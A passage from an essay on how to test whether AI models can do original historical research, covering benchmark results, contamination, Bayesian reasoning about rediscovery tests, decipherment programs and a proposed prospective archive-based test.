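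That is closer than any result Danziger reported for the baptistery, though still wrong. The guess would be less impressive if the model had notes from earlier sessions, which some of these tools keep, showing that Clifford is an environmental historian. Clifford then gave Fable the book, and it produced an objection that no reviewer had raised: London's Progressives had won a county election in March 1898 on a promise of municipal gas and water, five months before the famine began, so West Ham might have followed a wider trend. Clifford still holds to the argument but now makes a narrower claim for the famine.

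Clifford also asked several models a loaded question about how increasing violence on cotton plantations had helped to modernise the American economy. Most, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, presented one historian's contested thesis as fact. Claude Fable 5.1's answer began with the source of the claim and the fact that other scholars dispute it. This is only one question, but the answer included the kind of caveat that was missing when ChatGPT and Claude answered about the consecration of 1059.

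### Do scores collapse on harder tests?

Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five tests of historical ability and found that scores fall sharply when the questions are no longer in the training data, when the subject widens from the West to the whole world, and when models have to write an answer instead of choosing one. Hutchinson concludes that the models are good at recognising patterns but can't yet reason historically. The article came out in March 2026, but Hutchinson submitted it in November 2025, before any of the 2026 models existed.

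Later results support some of this, but least of all the claim that models do worse on written answers. The best models got nearly full marks on the Polish exam, which consists largely of written answers, while the best model got only 46% on the Seshat test, which is multiple choice. Models did score low on written answers in ProHist-Bench, but relative to historians, they did better on reasoning and essays than on plain facts. How obscure the subject is and how strictly the examiner marks seem to matter more than whether the model has to write.

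The claim about geography has more support, at least for weaker models. Six of the eight models in the Polish study did worse on Polish history than on world history, by 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points. The difference was negligible for the top two. The gap may be closing as models improve, or a school exam may now be too easy to show it.

Contamination is the hardest to judge. The Polish papers and their official answers are online, so the models could have seen them, although they didn't do noticeably better on the oldest paper than on the newest. Clifford's West Ham question is some evidence for Hutchinson's view, because Fable gave the standard account, which is in many books, but missed the argument found mainly in one book.

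Comparing separate tests can't really settle any of this, because they differ in their questions, markers and models. It would be better to change one thing at a time. For example, someone could give the same current model the same Seshat questions with and without the four options, and see how far the score falls.

### Right answers and doing history

Some historians think all these tests measure the wrong thing. A blogger whose post appears on Bubbles complains that the makers of ProHist-Bench don't seem to know what doing history is. The blogger says AI can make music if music means "orderly sounds coming out of a box", but not if it means an art that people create. On this view, a model that answers set questions about the examination system isn't doing history.

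Clifford makes the related point that historians ask new questions because of the times they live in. Someone worried about climate change, for example, may look for droughts in 1898. Fable can help with such a question once somebody has asked it, but it has no need of its own to understand the past and would discuss baseball just as readily. *Benchmarking and the Construction of Entities in the Humanities* (2026) adds that benchmarking begins before any scoring, when researchers define the things they will measure. In the Seshat test, somebody had to define the features before a model could be right or wrong about them.

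If the objection is that history is by definition something people do, no score can count for or against a model, and the objection isn't about ability. A historian deciding whether to trust a model's transcription or proposed date still needs to know how often the model gets such things wrong, and the tests measure that.

The version about new questions is more serious. The best reply is that choosing a question and answering it are separate skills, even if good historians have both. Danziger needed a reason to care about the baptistery, but also had to find that nobody before the seventeenth century mentions the consecration, and a marker can check whether a model finds that too. But all of these tests except Breen's informal trial supply the question, so they don't test the step that Clifford thinks depends on living in a particular time. To test that step, historians would have to judge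 questions that models had come up with, preferably without knowing which came from colleagues.

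## What success on solved cases says about unsolved ones

Suppose a model passes the baptistery test without ever having had access to Danziger's article, does as well when the names are changed, and gives the same answer in most runs. A historian might then want to ask it about a church whose builder is unknown, and to believe the answer. To do so, the historian would first have to infer from the pass that the model has a general ability to form new interpretations, and then infer from that ability that its answer about this church is correct.

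### How unsolved cases differ

If a case has been solved, enough evidence must have survived to support an answer. An unsolved case may lack that evidence. For example, if the charter that named a church's builder burned in 1300, the best reply may be that nobody can tell who built it. An evaluator who uses only solved cases never rewards that reply, so a model that always names a builder will look better than one that says when the evidence is insufficient. One easy remedy is to include some cases from which the evaluator has removed the decisive evidence.

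The useful sources are also easier to find for solved cases. Anyone preparing a packet on the baptistery knows to include the nun's four pages of notes, because Danziger already picked them out of a library. For the other church, someone has to choose which of thousands of notebooks might contain the relevant page.

Finally, someone can recognise the right answer to a solved case. On an open question, a historian may have ten different answers and no known answer to check them against, so a model that is right one time in ten is of little use unless something else can pick out the right one. When Du and Chung let their agents explore without a paper to match, they had to rerun experiments to see which findings held up, but historians can't rerun past events.

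### What a pass is worth

How much a pass should change an evaluator's mind depends on how often a model *without* the ability would pass too. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

P(ability | pass) = P(pass | ability) × P(ability) / P(pass)

In an invented example, an evaluator starts with a 20% estimate of the chance that the model can form new interpretations. A model with this ability would pass the test 80% of the time. A model without it would pass a leaky test 70% of the time, by remembering the answer or picking up hints, and a clean test 10% of the time, by luck.

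For the leaky test, the belief after a pass is (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.72 = 0.22. For the clean test, it is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08) = 0.67. The same method works for a failure, using the chances of failing (0.2 with the ability, and without it 0.3 on the leaky test or 0.9 on the clean test).

| | Leaky test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the test | 0.20 | 0.20 |
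| Belief after a pass | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Belief after a failure | 0.14 | 0.05 |

A pass on the leaky test hardly changes the belief. Sixteen such passes would change it as much as one pass on the clean test, but only if the passes were independent evidence. They probably aren't, because a model that has read about one solved case has probably read about the others.

A failure on the clean test looks like fairly strong evidence that a model lacks ability only because an able model would usually pass. If the questions were so piecemeal that an able model would pass just 30% of the time, a failure would lower the probability that the model is able from 0.20 to 0.16.

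The second inference reduces confidence more. Suppose the evaluator puts the probability that the model is able at 0.67, an able model answers 80% of answerable questions correctly, and half of all open questions have enough surviving evidence to answer. The chance that the model is right about the unexplained church is then roughly 0.67 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.27, ignoring lucky guesses. So a model can do very well on a clean test and still be wrong about most open questions.

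### Arguments from known cases

The Einstein Test proposal cites the maxim that the past is the best predictor of the future, and suggests that success on past breakthroughs could signal a potential for new ones. The test's rules are meant to keep later knowledge out, which in the example above means bringing the 70% down towards 10%. If the rules achieved that, a pass would be strong evidence.

The maxim fits rediscovery tests less well than it seems to, because they use questions that have already been answered. When a university hires a physicist on her record, that record consists of questions that were open when she answered them. The proposers seem to recognise this, since they also want a prospective version, in which a system that has passed the first test gets everything known today and has to find something new.

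Ross King, whose group built Adam, a laboratory robot that formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes, is stricter. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) accepts that rediscovering a known law can help to show a system's competence, but says it "does not establish scientific creativity". Because the answer may have leaked, King prefers a prospective test. Researchers would record the question, the available information, the system's set-up and every human contribution beforehand, then check the system's answer by experiment, observation or formal proof.

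The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because a rise from 0.20 to 0.67 is a real gain in confidence but far from enough to establish anything. King's standard is also practical, at least in biology. Every two years, entrants in a competition called CASP predict the shapes of proteins whose structures have not yet been released. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won scientists' confidence there in 2020 by predicting structures it could not have seen far more accurately than earlier systems had.

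New evidence is a less reliable check on a model's answer in history than in science. King remarks that nature is honest, meaning that the physical world doesn't set out to deceive the scientist, but historians can't assume this of their sources. Del Migliore, for example, made up an inventor of eyeglasses. A newly found document might therefore support a model's answer and still be false.

Others use failures on known cases to argue that AI lacks the ability. Danziger concluded from three chatbots' failures that drawing new connections is far beyond current AI. His test was closer to the piecemeal version above than to the clean one, so the failures should only slightly lower our confidence in AI's ability.

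Zahavy makes a more general argument that language models can't make a leap like Einstein's. He rejects the view that discovery is a kind of data compression, a search for the shortest rule that fits the observations. When Einstein began work on gravity in 1907, experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's weight is proportional to its inertia. Newton's theory failed only on the slight drift of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and it might well have explained the drift with Vulcan rather than curved space.

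Einstein imagined that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and he built general relativity from that idea. Zahavy thinks that language models can't take this step because they lack the physical sense to imagine it, but that AI could do the tedious work that followed. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but dropped them because of a mistaken assumption about weak gravity that took two years to correct. Zahavy expects that current systems could find such a mistake.

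This is a plausible account of how Einstein did it, but a machine might reach the same result by a different method, as BACON did with Kepler's third law. Zahavy also says that the ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a hidden rule from two to five examples, already test the logical part of the leap. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). If Zahavy is right about what the puzzles require, AI now lacks only the physical imagination.

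That may matter a great deal for explaining gravity but much less for history. Explaining a church means imagining what a bishop or a countess wanted, and models have been trained on a great deal of writing about what people want. Zahavy believes every field needs some version of the leap, but designs the proposed remedy, a simulated physical world, for the physical sciences.

General relativity is also such a hard test that failing it is almost no evidence that a model lacks ability. If only one able model in a hundred would pass, a failure lowers the example's probability that a model is able from 0.200 to 0.198. Nearly every physicist alive in 1907 would also have failed, and many of them went on to answer other open questions.

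### From solved scripts to unsolved ones

Decipherment offers direct evidence on whether success on solved cases carries over to unsolved ones, because researchers have tested their programs on scripts that people can already read and then tried them on undeciphered scripts.

*Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (Luo, Cao and Barzilay, 2019) describes a program that matches words in a lost language with their cognates in a known relative. Cognates are words with a common origin, such as English "father" and German "Vater". The program starts with a word list from each language and gives every possible pair equal weight. A small neural network learns from the current pairs how signs in one language correspond to letters in the other, and uses this to predict how each lost word would look in the known language. A second procedure then finds the set of pairs with the fewest letter differences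 overall between the predicted and real words. The network retrains on the new pairs, and the cycle repeats.

Scholars can read Ugaritic, an ancient Semitic language. The program correctly matched 65.9% of Ugaritic cognates with Hebrew words in the realistic setting, where many words have no match, compared with 60.4% for the best earlier result. It scored 67.3% on Linear B when half the words had no match, and 84.7% when every word had one.

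These scores are impressive, but the researchers had already answered the hardest question by telling the program to compare Linear B with Greek. None of the experts Ventris consulted in 1950 had seriously considered Greek. The word list also came from a modern lexicon of Linear B, with the uncertain translations removed. The program therefore did well at the part of the decipherment that remained once the language had been identified.

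It also relied on what linguists know about how languages change. When the researchers removed the rule that letters keep roughly the same order in both words, accuracy on Ugaritic fell to zero.

In a follow-up, *Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior*, Luo, Hartmann and colleagues (2020) tried to do without some of this help. They dropped the assumption that the text was already divided into words, and added a way to measure which known language is closest. They tested the new program on Ugaritic and on Gothic, an extinct Germanic language. For Gothic, they counted a success if the right match was among the program's top ten suggestions.

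When the program had no word divisions and no information about the sounds of the letters, its success rate was 82% with Proto-Germanic as the known language, 21% with Old Norse and 5% with Old English. Its success thus depended mostly on how closely the known language was related to Gothic. The 82% is also a little circular, since linguists reconstructed Proto-Germanic, an ancestor of Gothic, partly from Gothic itself.

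The researchers then turned to Iberian, a language written in what is now Spain before and during Roman rule, which nobody can translate. The measure of closeness had correctly picked out the relatives of Gothic and Ugaritic. For Iberian it found no clear relative, although Basque stood out slightly. This agrees with what most specialists believe, and not forcing a match counts in the program's favor. But expert opinion is the only support for the result, because there is no known answer to check it against.

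On the unsolved language, the researchers could score the program only on the small part that was already solved, a number of Iberian names with known Latin spellings. Scholars know these spellings from a bronze tablet in Latin that records a grant of Roman citizenship to some Iberian soldiers. The program's top ten matches for those names included the right one 60% of the time, or 75% when it was given the sounds of the signs.

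Programs of this kind keep improving on the known scripts. Tamburini (2025), in *On automatic decipherment of lost ancient scripts relying on combinatorial optimisation*, reports better cognate matching than earlier systems on the established tests and on three new ones. It isn't clear how much this helps with the unknown scripts, because the scripts already deciphered were, by and large, the easier ones. Adkins (2026), in *Cracking the code*, points out that every deciphered language had an anchor, usually a text in two languages or a known relative, and that Linear A, the older Cretan script from which Linear B developed, has neither. The unknown scripts also have less surviving text. According to Long Now's *The Codes AI Can't Crack*, ancient Greek survives in tens of thousands of inscriptions and cuneiform in hundreds of thousands of tablets, while the undeciphered scripts have thousands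 or sometimes hundreds.

### Readings that prove nothing

An unsolved script also makes it easy to mistake a bad answer for a good one. Raghavendra (2026) demonstrates this for the Indus script in *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment*, using what is in effect a very elaborate null control. The script survives in several thousand inscriptions from Bronze Age Pakistan and north-west India, most with fewer than five signs, and scholars dispute whether it records a language. In January 2025 the government of Tamil Nadu offered a million dollars for a decisive decipherment.

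Raghavendra wrote a program that generated 3,000 inscriptions for an imaginary society. A seal might name a god, a guild, a rank and an allowance of goods. Every inscription has a meaning, but no sign stands for a sound or a word. Raghavendra then applied the statistical tests that researchers have used on the Indus signs. Six of the tests had published rules clear enough to apply exactly, and all six put the imaginary signs in the same category as the Indus signs.

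The next step was an attempt at decipherment. A search procedure assigned a letter to each sign and adjusted the assignments until as many inscriptions as possible split into dictionary words. It worked in English, Sanskrit and Tamil, giving three incompatible readings of signs that do not spell anything.

Two checks showed that the readings were unreliable. The letters the procedure worked out from some of the inscriptions fitted the others less well, and different runs produced different letters. Ventris's sound values had passed the first check, because they also fitted the Pylos tablet, which he had not used to work them out.

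Raghavendra designed the imaginary signs with the Indus statistics in mind, so the experiment can't show how often a real system of emblems would pass, or what the Indus signs are. It does show that a high share of dictionary words is poor evidence on its own.

In June 2026, AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* reported that Tom Di Mino, an AI engineer and amateur linguist, believes the script records an extinct Semitic language related to Hebrew. The blogger mentions knowing Di Mino socially. Experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim. On 4 December 2026, National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* described the controversy over a preprint that claims to have decoded the Indus language. The most persuasive evidence for either claim would be a sensible reading of inscriptions that the decipherer had not used, preferably ones with a picture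 or a find-spot to check the reading against.

### Scoring questions by later research

Backtesting takes its name from finance, where traders try out a strategy on old prices. Mao's astronomy test works the same way. Once a system has proposed questions from papers published before a cutoff, nobody may edit the questions. For each one, a program retrieves the eight most similar papers from after the cutoff, and a judge decides whether they answered the question, partly addressed it, raised it without settling it, or did not address it. The judge also decides whether later work supported or refuted the assumption behind the question.

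Here the system picks the questions, and many of them turn out to have no answer yet. This removes one difference between solved and unsolved cases that remains in a rediscovery test, where the evaluator picks a question because somebody has already answered it.

Mao compared two ways of producing questions, with 125 from each. In one, a language model proposed them. In the other, the system first organised the published evidence, looking for claims that conflict or that rest on a single set of data. Later papers answered 39% of the questions from organised evidence and 15% of the model's own. They refuted the assumption behind 13% of the questions from organised evidence and none of the model's own. As a baseline, 11% of questions made from random templates were answered. A version that organised the evidence without a language model also beat the model working alone, so most of the benefit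 seems to come from organising the evidence.

Mao's earlier *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used ten questions and a cutoff at the end of 2020. In one example, astronomers had reported surprisingly little water in the atmosphere of the planet HD 209458 b, and the system generated the question of whether the shortage was real or an artefact of the analysis. In 2025, new analyses found a normal amount of water.

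A historical version would look much the same. If a system given everything published on Florence up to 2023 had asked for the earliest source of the 1059 consecration, it would have scored very well, because Danziger's article answered that question in 2024 by undermining the assumption behind it.

Still, the ten-question study also let in later knowledge, through its questions. The system read only old papers, but a human editor working in 2026 merged and reworded some of the questions and reframed one for the backtest. One of the final questions asks whether observations by the James Webb Space Telescope have confirmed predictions made before its launch. The telescope launched in December 2021, a year after the cutoff, so the wording assumes an event that was still in the future.

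The scoring also measures how much attention a question got as much as how good it was. Later papers at least touched on 73% of the random questions, so it isn't surprising that they touched on all ten in the earlier study. In history, where a few dozen people may work on a subject, a good question could easily go unanswered for decades because nobody happened to take it up.

### Where answers check themselves

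AI can now answer some open questions in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

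Zahavy recounts that AI systems reached silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which have known answers, in 2024 and gold-medal standard in 2025, and that in the same period some began to produce verified solutions to open research questions. This fits the reasoning behind the Einstein Test. Olympiad problems are new each year, so the systems probably hadn't seen the answers in training. One sequence of events in one field doesn't prove that success on the olympiad predicted success on open questions, but it is better evidence that ability carries over from solved to unsolved problems than anything in decipherment.

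A 9% success rate is valuable in mathematics because people can identify the correct 9%. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, and mathematicians can read the rest. Checking can also expose errors, and OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day over a sign error. If a model offered explanations for 4,000 medieval churches, 9% of the explanations might also be right. But a historian who needed a week to investigate each one would take 77 years, and many of the investigations would not establish whether the explanation was right.

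A solved cipher is probably the nearest historical equivalent to a proof. Kitson (2026), in *'Mixed feelings' as AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, reports that AI cracked within hours a coded wartime message ordered by Napoleon, which had gone unsolved for more than 200 years. A solution to a long cipher largely confirms itself, because a wrong key hardly ever turns pages of code into sensible prose. Raghavendra's signs show the risk in the opposite situation, where the texts are short and the solver has plenty of freedom. A proposed explanation of a patron's motive is even harder to confirm, because several explanations can fit the same facts.

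### What could check a new interpretation

A historical explanation can still have consequences that researchers can check later, mainly through unread documents, excavation and scientific dating. These methods can confirm some parts of an explanation much more easily than others. They provide the strongest evidence when they are independent of one another and of the evidence the explanation was based on.

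Unread documents can settle the most questions. Archives hold uncatalogued boxes, and many governments keep files closed for a fixed number of years. A building account might name the patron, and a letter might even give a motive. But finding no record proves little. If a box of convent papers doesn't show who paid for the church, the explanation may be wrong, or the nuns may have kept those accounts elsewhere.

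Excavation mostly provides evidence about the order and dates of events. A coin sealed under an undisturbed floor shows that the floor is no older than the coin. A burnt layer beneath the foundations would support the claim that the patron was replacing a church lost to fire. But archaeologists seldom dig where historians would like them to, and nobody will excavate beneath the Florence baptistery just to test an AI system.

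Tree rings in a roof beam can sometimes give the exact year the tree was felled, although builders also reused old timber. Radiocarbon usually gives a range of decades, and the range for the lime pits in Florence covers the full reigns of both Alexander II and Gregory VII. A better date could rule out Tigler's chronology, but it would have to be accurate to within a few years to show which pope was reigning. Even an exact date could not show that Gregory wanted to make amends for Bishop Mezzabarba.

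Motives are the hardest part to check, and the best approach is probably to ask what else would be true if the proposed motive were correct. If a bishop rebuilt a parish church to win back people who had stopped coming to be baptised, the registers or complaints from neighbouring priests might show people returning soon afterwards. A rival explanation, such as a rich widow's wish for a family tomb, would give no reason to expect that return.

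### A design for a prospective test

Suppose that an Italian archive is about to catalogue the papers of forty small parishes, which no historian has read. Each parish has a church that somebody rebuilt between 1500 and 1650, and nobody knows for certain who paid, when or why. The archive and the numbers here are invented, but cataloguing projects of this sort do happen. The test could run as follows:

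1. **Take every case.** The evaluator uses all forty churches, including the dull ones, so that nobody can choose favourites. The archivists confirm that no one has transcribed or photographed the papers.
2. **Fix the evidence.** The model gets everything in print about the forty churches and their region, with web search off. The historians in step 4 get the same collection.
3. **Record the answers.** For each church, the model divides 100% among the possible patrons, including "somebody else", and does the same for the decades. It explains the patron's reasons and makes at least one prediction about the unread papers that would be unlikely to come true if the explanation were wrong. It also ranks the forty sets of papers by how likely each is to settle its question. The evaluator records the model's version, the prompts and every human hint, then publishes a digital fingerprint of the answers.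 This is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word, so the answers themselves can stay sealed.
4. **Add comparisons.** Several historians of the region answer the same questions within a time limit. The evaluator also notes what a simple rule would say, such as "accept the standard guidebook". As a null control, the model repeats the task with the evidence for each church swapped for another's. If those predictions come true as often as the real ones, they were too general to mean anything.
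5. **Read the papers.** Archivists who haven't seen any of the answers write down what each set of papers says about the rebuilding. They then mark every prediction true, false or undecided, without knowing who made it.
6. **Score everything.** For each prediction, the evaluator squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A prediction made at 70% scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The evaluator reports the undecided cases separately.

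The test needs forty churches because many of the papers won't identify the patron. If they do so in twenty cases, and the guidebook is right about 40% of the time, a method with the guidebook's success rate would get 14 or more right less than once in a hundred attempts. Luck would therefore be a poor explanation for a model that got 14 right. If the papers settled only five cases, the same method would get at least four right about 9% of the time, so luck would be harder to rule out for a model that got four. A single building, even a famous one, isn't enough to tell whether a model is good or just lucky.

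The ranking in step 3 tests whether a model can identify where to look for evidence, which rediscovery tests don't measure. A historian with an open question has to make that decision, and a model that could reliably pick which boxes to open first would be useful even if its explanations were mediocre.

Cataloguing can take years, and by then the test's result will describe an obsolete model from 2026. The evaluator could partly make up for this by adding newer models' answers each year, as long as the remaining papers stay unread. Results from forty parishes in one region may also be a poor guide to how well AI reasons about Bronze Age Crete.

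A prospective test can cover only questions that somebody will soon be able to answer with new evidence, and no design can remove that limit. Success on those questions is much closer to the real task than success on the baptistery. But for many of the questions historians care about most, there is no unexamined evidence to find. Historians would have to judge a model's answers to those by its record on other questions and by how well each argument holds up to criticism.
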